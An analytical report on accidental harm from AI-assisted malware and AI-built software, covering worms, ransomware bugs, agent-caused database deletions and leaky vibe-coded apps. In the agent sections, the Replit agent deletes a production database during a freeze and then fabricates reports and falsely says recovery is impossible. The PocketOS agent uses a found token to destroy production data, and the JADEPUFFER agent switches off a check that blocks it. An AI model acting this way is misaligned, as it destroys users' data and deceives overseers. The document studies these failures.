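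As with Morris's worm, nobody can recall these worms once they are released. Some companies even reinfect themselves. The incident-response firm Sygnia has handled cases in which a victim had published poisoned packages to its customers and also used them internally, so restoring a cleaned system could start the infection again. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports Sygnia's advice to rebuild from trusted sources, because deleting the bad package is not enough.

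### Which of its effects were mistakes?

Much of the worst damage from Shai-Hulud looks deliberate. Somebody programmed the second-wave worm to try to delete the contents of the user's home directory, where most personal files are kept, if it could not reach the accounts it needed to steal data and spread. Cross (2026) reports in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* that the Tensorlake variant also deleted the home directory if a victim cancelled the stolen access keys for GitHub, the site where many developers store their code. Cancelling stolen keys is normally the first thing a victim should do, but here anyone who did it before cleaning the machine would lose their files.

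The exposure of stolen secrets is harder to classify. In the first two waves, the worm posted what it had stolen to public GitHub pages, where other criminals could copy it. The operators almost certainly knew that anyone could see those pages, so the exposure itself was planned. But they may have given no thought to what strangers would do with the keys, which would be recklessness or negligence under the *Model Penal Code*.

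Because the source code was released, damage from a variant that appeared after May 2026 could be the work of the original group or of anyone who had downloaded a copy. Similarity to earlier versions no longer identifies the operator. A copycat who ran the code without reading it might not know that it could delete files. The operator would then cause damage that only the author had intended, much as a Sicarii affiliate may spread a coding error that someone else made. No published case shows that this has happened. ChainDrop is a Shai-Hulud variant, but that alone doesn't show how well its operators understood it.

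### The bug in the LiteLLM malware

The clearest recent mistake of this kind came in March 2026, in TeamPCP's attack on LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use AI models from many companies. A tool running inside the code editor of an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch automatically downloaded the poisoned version of the package.

The malware was meant to steal passwords and keys quietly and to install itself across any cluster of linked machines it found. It was set to run whenever a Python program started, but it also started a Python program itself, which triggered it again. The processes multiplied until the engineer's machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) identifies this as a bug.

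The poisoned version had gone online at 10:52 UTC on March 24 and was withdrawn by 20:15 that day. FutureSearch reported minimal damage to itself and no leak of user data. The crash also drew attention to the theft, which the attackers presumably did not want.

As in 1988, copies built up on a machine until it could do nothing else. But this happened within each computer and did not make the malware spread any further. Most of the harm victims had to fear was the theft of their keys, which the attackers intended. TeamPCP was an organized criminal group, so its bug is evidence that capable attackers release code without catching obvious faults, whether or not an AI model helped write it.

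### What a professional can check and a novice cannot

In *Responsible Cyber Offense* (2021), Perri Adams, Dave Aitel, George Perkovich and JD Work argued that governments should hold their own hacking operators to a standard of care. They assumed that states would keep breaking into one another's computers, and wanted them to spare bystanders. They said operators should test their tools before using them, limit automated functions, and make sure that criminals can't take over the access an operation creates. As a bad example, they cited the mass break-in to Microsoft Exchange email servers in early 2021, which left many machines with back doors that other attackers could use.

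States do not always behave this way, as the 2017 NotPetya attack showed. But a state agency can at least build a realistic copy of the target's network, pay people who did not help write the tool to look for faults, and cancel the operation if they find one. It also has a reason to be careful, because a government that damages its allies' hospitals has to answer to those allies.

A novice can do very little of this. Running a trial is easy, but as the figures above suggest, ten rounds on a few machines can't show whether a worm will die out or reach thousands. To find out whether the spread has limits, the novice has to read the code or trust someone who has. The novice can ask the AI model that wrote the code, but can't check its answer, which may be as unsupported as the JADEPUFFER agent's claim of a backup.

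The third precaution depends on choice as much as skill. An operator can see without deep knowledge that posting stolen keys on a public page lets anyone use them. Deciding not to release self-copying software also takes no expertise, and it is the only precaution that would reliably have prevented the 1988 overload.

### Has a novice's worm escaped control?

No public case shows an AI-assisted novice losing control of a worm they had released. Morris was an expert working decades before AI coding tools existed. Nobody has shown that novices were behind Shai-Hulud or its successors, and the most destructive features of those worms were deliberate. The LiteLLM malware did malfunction, but its operators were experienced criminals, and the fault crashed machines without widening the attack. Researchers in Toronto have built an AI-driven worm, but only as an experiment.

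Ransomware usually comes with a note and a demand for money, which give investigators a gang to study. A worm comes with no explanation, so the absence of a known case is weaker evidence that none has occurred. Spafford read Morris's entire program and still could not tell what its author had wanted, and reporters learned who had written it from people, not from the code. If one of the Shai-Hulud variants since May was a beginner's copy that went further than intended, the published record would probably look much as it does now.

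## What damage do well-meaning beginners do with AI-built software and agents?

People who set out to build something useful have little reason to hide what went wrong, so we often know more about their accidents than about those of criminals. Some post a full account the next day. Their motives are also clear, since no founder wants to lose the company's database, whereas investigators have to guess at the motives behind Sicarii.

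In most published cases, either an AI agent deletes data on a live system, or an app does what its maker asked but also lets strangers read its users' data. People notice a deletion almost at once, but an app can expose data for months before an outsider happens to look.

### Replit: a deletion during a freeze

Software companies normally keep their production database, the one in daily use, apart from the copies they develop and test on. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the online community SaaStr, was using Replit, where an AI agent writes and runs the code, to build a front end for a database of business contacts. After nine days of work, Lemkin told the agent to make no more changes. The agent deleted the production database anyway, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, Dhaka Stream reported.

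According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said the agent then made up reports and user data. It also told him that nobody could undo the deletion. The Stack noted that he seems to have believed this, although Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and could restore a project with one click. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

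The permanent loss was therefore small, but a user who believed the false statement about recovery might have given up on data that still existed. Someone who knew how such platforms work would probably have looked for a backup first.

Masad wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", but it was, because an agent doing development work had access to the production database. Replit responded by separating the development and production databases and making rollback safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. Unlike a freeze, separation works even if the agent disobeys instructions, because an agent with no access to the live data can't delete it.

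### PocketOS: a test environment with a way out

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its production database on April 24, 2026, although it already had a separate test environment. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the day after the loss.

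Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent was doing a routine task in the test environment when it ran into credentials that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, and that volume held the production database. The agent used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realized how much that token allowed.

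TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes how Railway let a single request erase a volume, along with the backups stored on it, without asking for confirmation. PocketOS had instructed the agent in writing not to run destructive commands unless asked, but the instructions worked no better than Lemkin's freeze.

The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor. It hurt the rental companies as well as PocketOS. Crane wrote that some could not operate without the software. The companies had chosen PocketOS but had no say in which agent it used or what the agent could access.

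PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand and eventually got the data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*. The Verge advised some caution about the details because part of the story came from the agent's own explanation. Logs can show which request deleted the volume, but an agent's written "confession" is weak evidence of why, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

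Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. A token that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the deletion, and backups stored elsewhere would have made it much less serious. A confirmation step might also have helped, but only if a person had to confirm. An agent may switch off a check that blocks it, as JADEPUFFER's agent did.

### Later deletions

In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026). The developer had given it unrestricted rights, and the backups restored only part of the data. In September, a coding agent deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled Windows junctions, which are links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another (SC Media UK, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*).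 A program that clears out one folder can therefore delete files stored elsewhere.

An October case is disputed. Sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent with access to a production server had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show, weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the backup had also failed, so the producers had to recut the season from the raw footage. TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. If the newspaper's sources are right, both explanations could be partly true, since somebody gave the agent access to the server.

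How much people lost depended mostly on the backups. Replit restored everything, the developer in July got part of the data back, and the television producers lost months of editing. This is some evidence that making actions reversible limits the damage, but four or five very different cases aren't enough to tell by how much.

It is hard to say how common such deletions are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* verified 344 of 7,246 reported incidents between September 2023 and May 2026. In 188 of those 344, an agent harmed a production system with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security. Its count can't be converted to a rate because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without trouble. The count also concerns businesses, so it provides little evidence about beginners.

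### Apps that work and leave their data open

Many AI-built apps store their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. The app runs in the visitor's browser and contacts the database directly, using a key that every visitor receives. This is safe if the database has rules, known as row-level security, that limit which records each visitor may read or change. If a table has no such rules, anyone with the key can read all of it.

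The app's maker is unlikely to notice the fault, because they see the right records when they log in and conclude that the app works. To find it, they would have to query the database for records that a stranger should not be able to get, and a beginner may not know that this is possible.

Lovable lets people with no technical training describe an app in plain English and publish it with a working database. In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked at Lovable's competitor Replit, found that a Lovable app called Linkable exposed the email addresses of about 500 users. Linkable turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then scanned 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that 170 of them, or 10.3%, had inadequate access rules. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid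 services.

Palmer and Low checked only the homepages and did not log in, so they probably missed some exposed data. But a showcase isn't a random sample of apps, and both researchers had a commercial reason to find fault with Lovable. Others have since found the same problem on a larger scale.

In April 2025, Lovable added a security scanner. Palmer objected that it checked only whether access rules existed, not whether they were correct, which could give makers a false sense of security. A month later, Palmer could still add a record to Linkable's database and mark it as paid.

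### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Its founder wrote, "I didn’t write a single line of code", and credited AI with building it. On January 31, 2026, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its production database. In *Hacking Moltbook*, Wiz counted about 4.75 million exposed records, including 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations between agents, and 1.5 million tokens, each of which would let a stranger take over an agent's account. The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people.

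Some of the private messages contained keys for OpenAI accounts, so Moltbook's mistake could have cost its users money at an unrelated company. Strangers could also edit any post. Wiz considered this worse than the leak, because other agents read the posts and might follow instructions hidden in them.

Wiz traced the exposure to a single setting, but closing it took four rounds of repairs. The first came within two hours of Wiz contacting Moltbook. Wiz then found that it could still change posts, and later that more tables were open, including one with over 29,000 email addresses. The last repair came about three hours after first contact, which is fast, but the founder had help from specialists who knew where to look. Most makers of small apps don't have that help. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same simple exposure in many other vibe-coded apps.

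### How many apps are open?

Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg, produced the best measurement from 2026 with the newspaper Handelsblatt. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 159,041 Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026. They examined the 34,545 that used Supabase and found that 24,664 sent database records to the browser as soon as the page loaded, with no login, according to Cornelißen's *Lovable-Apps* (2026).

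Many of those records may be harmless, such as the products an online shop shows to everyone, so the researchers looked for personal data. They found email addresses on 7,403 sites, and an automated classifier flagged about 4,000 apps as exposing sensitive information such as passport scans and private messages. Ganglani's *Lovable AI Data Leak* (2026) reports this as 15.9% of Lovable apps that use Supabase, but that figure fits only as a share of the 24,664 apps that sent records without a login. As a share of all 34,545 apps, it is between 11% and 12%.

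This is probably an undercount for Lovable as a whole, because the researchers skipped apps that use the platform's own database feature and would have missed any that no crawler had reached. The classifier will also have produced both false positives and false negatives.

Other surveys used different samples and tests. UpGuard searched websites that use Supabase, regardless of who built them, for readable user tables, and blamed apps made by AI coding agents for the exposed data, according to Loupia's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (2026). Red Access searched for apps made with four popular tools. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported that it found about 5,000 containing sensitive corporate data, whereas SOFX's *RedAccess Finds 5,000 Vibe-Coded Apps Leaking Corporate and Medical Data* (2026) reported 5,000 with no login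 and close to 2,000 that appeared to expose private data. Claroc counted apps made with Grok Build that opened without a login, many of which were harmless, according to Popular AI's *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers. Some contained confidential data* (2026).

| Researchers | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Palmer and Low, March 2025 | 1,645 apps in Lovable's showcase | 170 with inadequate access rules |
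| Red Access, May 2026 | 380,000 public pages and apps from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify | About 2,000 or 5,000 with private or sensitive data, depending on the report |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 websites that use Supabase | 16,326 readable databases, 9,104 of them with personal data |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable apps that use Supabase | About 4,000 flagged as exposing sensitive data |
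| Claroc, November 2026 | Apps made with Grok Build | 35,578 that opened without a login |

Palmer counted apps with weak rules, while Crissy Field counted apps that left sensitive data in the open, so their figures (10.3% and 11% to 12%) don't show whether anything changed in the year and a half between them. None of these surveys compares AI-built apps with similar apps that professionals wrote by hand.

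The surveys also count data that strangers could read, whether or not anyone stole it. Stealing it takes little skill. According to Palmer, an engineer at Palantir independently found the Lovable flaw in April 2025 and publicly demonstrated it by extracting people's debts and home addresses. How often criminals have done the same is unknown.

### Who bears the loss?

An operator whose agent deletes a database usually suffers along with everyone else, but the maker of an app that exposes data may be unharmed because the data belongs to other people.

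In February 2026, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined an educational app that Lovable had featured on its site, where it had more than 100,000 views. The app's login check let in anonymous visitors and blocked people who had logged in. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts at universities such as UC Berkeley, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. Khan reported the problem to Lovable, but its support staff closed the ticket without replying.

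Students can choose whether to sign up for an app, but an app can also expose information about people who never used it. One of the Grok Build apps exposed a clinical briefing about an intensive care patient, who had presumably never heard of the app. Red Access found its examples while looking into AI tools that employees use without permission, so some of the affected companies may not know that the apps exist.

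Lovable disputes that it is responsible. According to the public record of the flaw Palmer reported, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the company's view is that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app. The record rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

This argument has some merit, because only the maker knows which data an app should show to everyone, and a platform that locked everything would break many legitimate sites. But Lovable sells to people who can't write code, and Palmer suspected that many of them did not understand the access rules or know that they were exposing anything. Such customers can accept responsibility in a contract without being able to meet it. The students were not Lovable's customers and had not accepted any responsibility.

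### Safer defaults

Default settings matter a great deal when makers don't know the settings exist. Some of the tools Red Access examined made apps public by default, and Fadilpašić's *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount* (2026) also attributes the Grok Build exposures to default options. Wiz recommended that AI tools switch on access rules automatically whenever they create a database.

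Since October 30, 2026, Supabase no longer makes new tables reachable from outside by default, though existing tables keep their old access, as Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* points out. It is too early to know how well this works. Crissy Field's scan data ends in September, so repeating the scan on apps created after the change would be a good test.

Defaults can't prevent every mistake. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* reports that developers often misapply or override access rules even where the platform switches them on, although Pluto, as a security vendor, has an interest in saying so. The app Khan examined had a login check, but its logic was faulty, and a safer default would not necessarily have fixed it.

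### Were these operators really beginners?

The best-known cases are limited evidence about novices. Crane ran a software company. Moltbook's founder wrote none of the site's code but claimed "a vision for the technical architecture" and may have been able to write some of the code. Lemkin, who built his whole app through an agent, is probably the closest to a novice. The surveys count apps and don't record their makers' skill, though Lovable's audience suggests that many of the makers could not have built the apps unaided.

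Professionals have similar failures. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 53% of organisations said AI agents had exceeded their intended permissions, though a company that sells AI security commissioned the survey. A Lovable employee maintained the Linkable site, a paid product where Palmer could still alter data two months after first reporting the problem.

Lovable's own engineers also made a mistake. In 2025, the company blocked outside access to the chats in which users of public projects told the AI what to build. SoftwareSeni's *Lovable’s 48-Day Exposure and the 6.6 Billion Dollar BOLA Vulnerability* recounts that on February 3, 2026, engineers accidentally reopened those chats while reorganizing the permissions system. Lovable's tests did not catch the error. Outside researchers reported it on February 22 and again on March 3, but the people handling the reports closed both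 without passing them on.

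## Is AI the cause, or did attackers always make such mistakes?

AI-written code in a broken tool is not enough to show that AI caused the fault. Lovable's professional engineers mistakenly reopened chats that the company had closed, and some criminals lost their victims' keys years before AI models could write a working program.

"AI broke this tool" combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

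- An AI model wrote the code.
- The model introduced the fault, as opposed to a person who edited the code or gave the instructions.
- The fault would not have occurred without AI.

A developer may introduce a fault while changing correct code from a model. A model may also make a mistake that the developer would have made anyway. Even when a person introduced the fault, AI can have been necessary for it, because a novice may not have been able to build the tool alone.

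### Comments, emojis and a list of countries

Investigators can rarely watch a criminal write malware, so they search the finished code for signs that an AI model wrote it. One sign is comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found comments and emojis in a script from the first Shai-Hulud worm and concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker had used a model to write it. This is evidence about who wrote one part of the worm, not about a fault in it.

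IBM had more evidence in the case of Slopoly, a remote-control script its researchers found while investigating an attack. Besides extensive comments, the script had logging, error handling, accurately named variables and an unused function that may have been left over from repeated prompting. A tidy human programmer might produce any of these. Finding them all together in malware is better evidence than a few emojis, but again it is evidence only that AI wrote the code.

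Comments survive in scripts, which attackers distribute as readable text, but disappear when a developer compiles a program into machine instructions, as VECT's developers did. Attackers who want to hide their use of AI can also delete the comments. Investigators are therefore most likely to recognize AI in the work of people who left them in, and those people may be careless in other ways too. This alone could make AI-written malware look more faulty than it is.

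The list of countries that the VECT ransomware spares is a clue to whether AI wrote part of it. Its Linux and ESXi versions check a machine's language and time zone, and stop without encrypting anything if it seems to be in one of several former Soviet states. Such checks were common before 2022. Most ransomware services took Ukraine off their lists around the start of the war, and many have since dropped the check, but VECT still has it and still spares Ukraine. Check Point Research suggests that either a model wrote this part from training data that grouped Ukraine with the other countries, or the developers used an old code base. The group says it built everything from scratch, which would count against the old code base, but its word is weak evidence.

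Even if a model wrote the country check, that is little evidence that a model also caused the lost nonces, because the Windows version has no country check and destroys large files in the same way.

VECT's other defects also don't show whether AI was the cause, because either an unsupervised model or a person in a hurry could have caused them. The Windows version contains code to detect 44 analysis tools but never runs it, and the group's first advertisement named the wrong cipher.

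Halcyon has moderate confidence only that AI tools may have been involved in Sicarii. It says that they "could have contributed" to the fault. The statement, as quoted by Computer Weekly, does not mention any sign of AI use in the code.

### JADEPUFFER's four lines of evidence

Clark gives four reasons for thinking an AI agent ran the June attack. The agent's code was full of comments explaining its choices. The agent recovered from failures very quickly. In sessions weeks apart, it read and acted on text it found on the target. The ransom note contained a payment address that appears throughout Bitcoin's documentation.

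Speed is the best of these signs. After a login failed, the agent tested two possible causes at once and sent 15 lines of new code to address the actual cause, all within 31 seconds. Hardly anyone could read the result, work out the cause and type the correction in that time. An ordinary script could react as fast, but only if its author had foreseen the failure, and Clark recorded several different kinds of failure.

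A simple scanner could not have acted on the text, but a person could have, so this points to AI only when combined with the speed. The payment address is much weaker evidence. Clark lists it as evidence but also calls it an unresolved question, because the operator may own that wallet.

This is strong evidence that an AI model wrote the commands, of which Clark counted more than 600. One of them displayed the encryption key without saving it, so the model probably introduced the fault, unless the operator had told it to destroy the data.

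### LiteLLM: a sloppy expert?

The LiteLLM malware was meant to steal from machines quietly, but it crashed them. According to *litellm Supply Chain Attack*, Andrej Karpathy, who coined "vibe coding", remarked that the theft could have gone unnoticed for days or weeks if the attacker had not vibe coded the malware. He was inferring the use of AI from the bug, which is sound only if people seldom write such bugs without AI.

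Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* describes a skilled attacker. TeamPCP published one poisoned version of the package and, 13 minutes later, a second that ran in far more situations. Trend Micro inferred from this that the attacker "understood Python's execution model deeply", and traced the group's tools back to December 2025, months before the attack. But another Trend Micro article (2026) on the same incident blames "a sloppy hacker".

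Both descriptions can be right. The second version introduced the bug, and an expert who reworks a program in 13 minutes has little time to test it. Haste would explain the bug even without AI, although AI may have made such fast work possible.

Investigators interpret attackers' speed inconsistently. FunkSec, a ransomware group that emerged in late 2024, produced seven versions of its program in six days. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) interprets that pace as a sign of AI assistance, whereas Trend Micro interpreted TeamPCP's pace as a sign of skill.

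| Case | Did AI write the code? | Did AI introduce the fault? | Would the fault have occurred without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, first wave | Probably, for one script | No fault at issue | Does not apply |
| Sicarii | Possibly | Halcyon raises the possibility | Unknown |
| VECT | One of two theories, about one feature | No direct evidence | Unknown |
| LiteLLM malware | Karpathy's guess, based on the bug | The same guess | Unknown |
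| JADEPUFFER, June 2026 | Almost certainly | Probably, if losing the key was a mistake | Unknown |

### Criminals lost keys before AI could code

The last column is hard to fill in partly because people have made very similar mistakes without AI. In November 2015, a new variant of the ransomware Power Worm encrypted each victim's files with a random key and kept no record of it. *Buggy ransomware locks up your data, then throws away the encryption key* (Cluley, 2015) explains that the ransomware's creator meant to use one key for every victim, apparently to avoid building a payment site and separate decryptors. More than ten years later, JADEPUFFER's victim was also left with encrypted data and no saved key.

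Another gang adapted Hidden Tear, a ransomware program that the Turkish programmer Utku Sen had published for teaching. Their version, Cryptear.B, saved the key in a file on the victim's desktop, then encrypted that file along with the others before sending it to the gang, so victims could not recover their files. Security Affairs' *Flawed RANSOM_CRYPTEAR ransomware makes impossible the file recovery* also reports Sen's claim that he planted weaknesses in Hidden Tear to catch unskilled criminals. The gang's mistake was separate from those weaknesses, which were supposed to help victims.

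Beginners kept using Hidden Tear anyway. Trend Micro's *Ransomware Recap* (2017) reported that open-source ransomware let "even novice hackers" develop dangerous versions, and that Hidden Tear activity rose 142% between January and March 2017.

Successful criminals made mistakes too. In late 2019, after the Ryuk ransomware had brought in hundreds of millions of dollars, its developers released a decryptor that cut one byte too many from the end of some large files. That byte was often padding, but many virtual disks and databases keep important information there, and Emsisoft's *Caution! Ryuk Ransomware decryptor damages larger files, even if you pay* warned that they would not load afterwards. Emsisoft, which repairs criminals' decryptors for victims who have paid, already described faulty tools as increasingly common.

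The Jest ransomware of 2020 looks the most like vibe coding. IBM X-Force, IBM's security research group, found that its developer had copied the encryption code from a website. The program had a button for checking payment and decrypting files. If a victim pressed it after paying, a misspelled message appeared saying that decryption was under way, but the program never started decrypting. It also sometimes added the ransomware's file extension to files without encrypting them. The researchers could not tell whether the attacker was careless, inexperienced or trying to destroy the data. They wrote their own decryptor, and their client recovered almost all its data.

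All of these came before late 2022, when ChatGPT brought AI coding to the general public, so human error is a safe explanation for them. Nitrogen is less certain. Coveware's *Nitrogen Ransomware* (2026) found that the group's program for ESXi servers overwrites four bytes of its public key before using it. Nobody has a private key that matches the damaged one, so nobody can restore the files. Coveware calls this a clear mistake by the developer and doesn't mention AI.

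Nitrogen derives from the Conti ransomware gang's source code, which leaked in March 2022. According to SECUINFRA's *CONTI’s Carbon Copy*, the program had barely evolved, which suggested that its makers lacked expertise. That would be enough to explain the fault. But a developer working in recent years could have used AI on the ESXi version, and Coveware doesn't mention AI, which doesn't rule it out. Somebody would probably have blamed a model for the same bug if the code had also contained emojis, which are often taken as a sign of AI.

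These older failures show that a fault's type is not enough to identify AI as its cause. They don't show how often people made such mistakes before AI, so AI may still have made them more common.

### Azov only looked like amateur work

Investigators can also mistake deliberate destruction for incompetence. In 2022, malware called Azov made files unreadable and left ransom notes full of political messages. Researchers at first took it for "skidsware", the work of script kiddies, probably because the notes were so strange.

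*Pulling the Curtains on Azov Ransomware* (Vinopal, 2022) showed that Azov's author was highly capable. The author wrote it by hand in assembly, a language close to the machine's own instructions that few malware authors would bother with. Azov inserted itself into other programs, changing its form each time, and used several techniques to frustrate analysts. It overwrote alternate 666-byte blocks of files with random data rather than encrypting them, so there was never a decryption key. Vinopal declined to name a motive but was certain that Azov was designed to destroy data.

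Azov also weakens a common argument for treating a lost key as an accident. In 2015, Vigilance Security Magazine asked Fred Touchette of the security company AppRiver whether Power Worm's fault might be deliberate. Touchette thought not, because malware that only destroys files would be much easier to make. But Azov's author put great effort into destroying files and still added a ransom note.

It is more useful to ask whether the program contains a serious attempt at recovery. VECT saves what is needed to restore small files, and one of the four nonces for every large one. Saving these would be pointless in a wiper, so this is good evidence of a mistake. The agent's code in the June JADEPUFFER attack has no comparable feature. Sicarii falls between the two. It creates a proper pair of keys, as working ransomware does, but discards the private key needed to decrypt the files, and a saboteur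 posing as an extortionist might do the same.

### Why the cases can't be turned into a rate

Broken malware makes a good story. PC Gamer's *A malware dev has committed a magnificent self-own* covered an apparently AI-coded package that was supposed to steal information but instead leaked its developer's access token. The package had only 676 downloads, and working malware with so few would be unlikely to reach a games magazine.

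A puzzling fault gives researchers a reason to ask who wrote the code, but when ransomware works, they usually have more urgent questions. One exception is Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025), which concluded that the FunkSec group appeared to use AI. The group had claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024, more than any other gang that month, though this number may be inflated because many of its leaked datasets were recycled.

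The selection problem can mislead us even if we correctly identify which programs AI helped write. Suppose 80% of ransomware developers use AI, and this doesn't change how often they make mistakes. About 80% of the broken programs would then contain AI-written code, and each could lead to a headline about vibe coding. To learn whether AI has an effect, we would also need to know what share of the working programs contained AI-written code.

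Unit 42's August 2026 study is the largest collection of this kind, with 405 samples, but it was not designed to test whether AI causes these mistakes. It included anything connected to AI, even cryptocurrency miners that just had "ChatGPT" in the filename. Only 12 samples had turned up on customers' computers, and seven of those were versions of FunkSec. Most of the rest were research code, security tests or ordinary malware with AI branding. The data from customers' machines ended in June 2025, before Sicarii, VECT and JADEPUFFER appeared. Unit 42 did not report how many of the ransomware samples could restore what they encrypted.

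Security companies supply most of this evidence, and an AI threat helps them sell protection. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) claimed that 80% of ransomware attacks were "AI-driven". Two of its four authors worked for the security company Safe Security. Gooding (2025) pointed out that it cited U.S. government advisories that never mention AI. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after experts ridiculed it, TechRadar reported in *Well, that is awkward*. Vendors can also profit from reassuring customers. Unit 42 plays down AI malware, but it also states that Palo Alto's products blocked every sample directed at a customer.

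Careful wording tends to disappear as a story spreads. Check Point's two theories about one feature of VECT became "likely partly vibe coded with AI or used an old code base" in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Ransomware accidentally destroys all files larger than 128KB, preventing decryption*. By May 21, less than a month after the original research, the headline of Wondrasek (2026), *VECT Ransomware Was Partly Vibe-Coded*, no longer mentioned the old code base. In the case of Sicarii, Halcyon said AI tools "could have" contributed to the error, but the software company Admin By Request later wrote that they "likely contributed". Counting articles would therefore greatly overstate how much the underlying research supports AI as the cause.

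Technical errors spread the same way. Several widely cited reports misidentified VECT's cipher, and Check Point thinks the mistake came from trusting the gang's own advertisement.

### What a fair comparison would need

To compare AI-written and human-written ransomware fairly, researchers would select programs without knowing whether they worked, such as every new one that a group of incident-response firms encountered in a year. They would then test whether the attackers could restore the files each program encrypts. Other researchers, who did not know those results, would determine whether AI had written the code. For this they would need chat logs from seized computers, AI companies' account records, or other evidence stronger than comments in the code.

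A study would need a large sample to show whether AI makes these mistakes more common. If 5% of human-written programs and 10% of AI-written ones destroyed data by mistake, researchers would need more than 400 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. These percentages are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Only a handful of public cases are even suspected of involving AI.

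Such a study could show that AI-written ransomware fails more often, but not that AI is the reason. If beginners rely on AI more than experts do, AI-written programs might fail more often because beginners wrote the prompts and nobody competent checked the code. Researchers would have to compare developers of similar skill, which is hard when they don't know how skilled the criminals are.

Comparing old and new ransomware would be a cheaper but less precise check. Security companies keep large archives of malware from before late 2022, and researchers could measure how much of the ransomware in them lost its decryption keys, then apply the same test to recent programs. An increase would not prove that AI was responsible, because ransomware has also changed in other ways since then. But if the rate had stayed the same, it would be hard to argue that AI makes the typical ransomware program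 more dangerous to its victims' data.

Even if attackers always made such mistakes, AI could be increasing the total damage. If it doubled the number of people releasing ransomware and the share of faulty programs stayed at 5%, there would be twice as many faulty programs in use.

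## Does AI let people act beyond what they understand?

A common worry is that AI, besides adding to the number of people releasing tools, has quickly increased what novices can do but not their ability to check the result. The increase in what they can do is easier to study, because a break-in or a solved exercise leaves evidence, while an unnoticed fault usually leaves none until it hurts someone.

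### Attackers who depend on AI

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a ransomware seller in Britain who seemed unable to write encryption code or fix problems without Claude, the company's AI model. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025 and charged between $400 and $1,200. The seller fits the definition of a novice well, but according to Anthropic, the product created a pair of keys for each infection and came with a separate decryptor.

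Someone who could not have written ransomware without help may have sold a version that can restore files, something Sicarii's developers failed to build. But Anthropic doesn't report testing the decryptor, and VECT's attackers could also restore files, but only small ones.

The same report covers North Koreans who hold remote programming jobs under false identities. North Korea used to train such workers for years. The workers Anthropic observed seemed unable to write code, find bugs or send a professional email without Claude, but their employers were apparently satisfied. Anthropic calls this competence "simulated rather than possessed". Unlike a lone ransomware seller, these workers normally have colleagues who review their code and may catch mistakes they can't.

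*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that used AI and broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The attacker looked for firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet and tried common passwords. AWS rated the attacker's skill as low to medium, a little higher than the "novice" in the title of TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries*.

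AWS found the attacker's notes and source code, which gave it an unusually good view of what the attacker understood. They are fairly direct evidence that AI let the attacker act beyond that understanding. AI had written attack plans with accurate commands, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan and could not work out why an attempt had failed. One AI-written scanning tool worked in ordinary cases but failed in unusual ones. When the attacker met sound defences, they recorded a failure in their notes and moved on to an easier target.

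The attacker kept victims' firewall settings and stolen passwords unencrypted, alongside the attack tools, on a server that anyone could reach. AWS treats this as the attacker's poor security, but it also created a risk of harm that the attacker probably didn't plan, because other criminals could have copied the files and used them. AWS doesn't say that anyone did.

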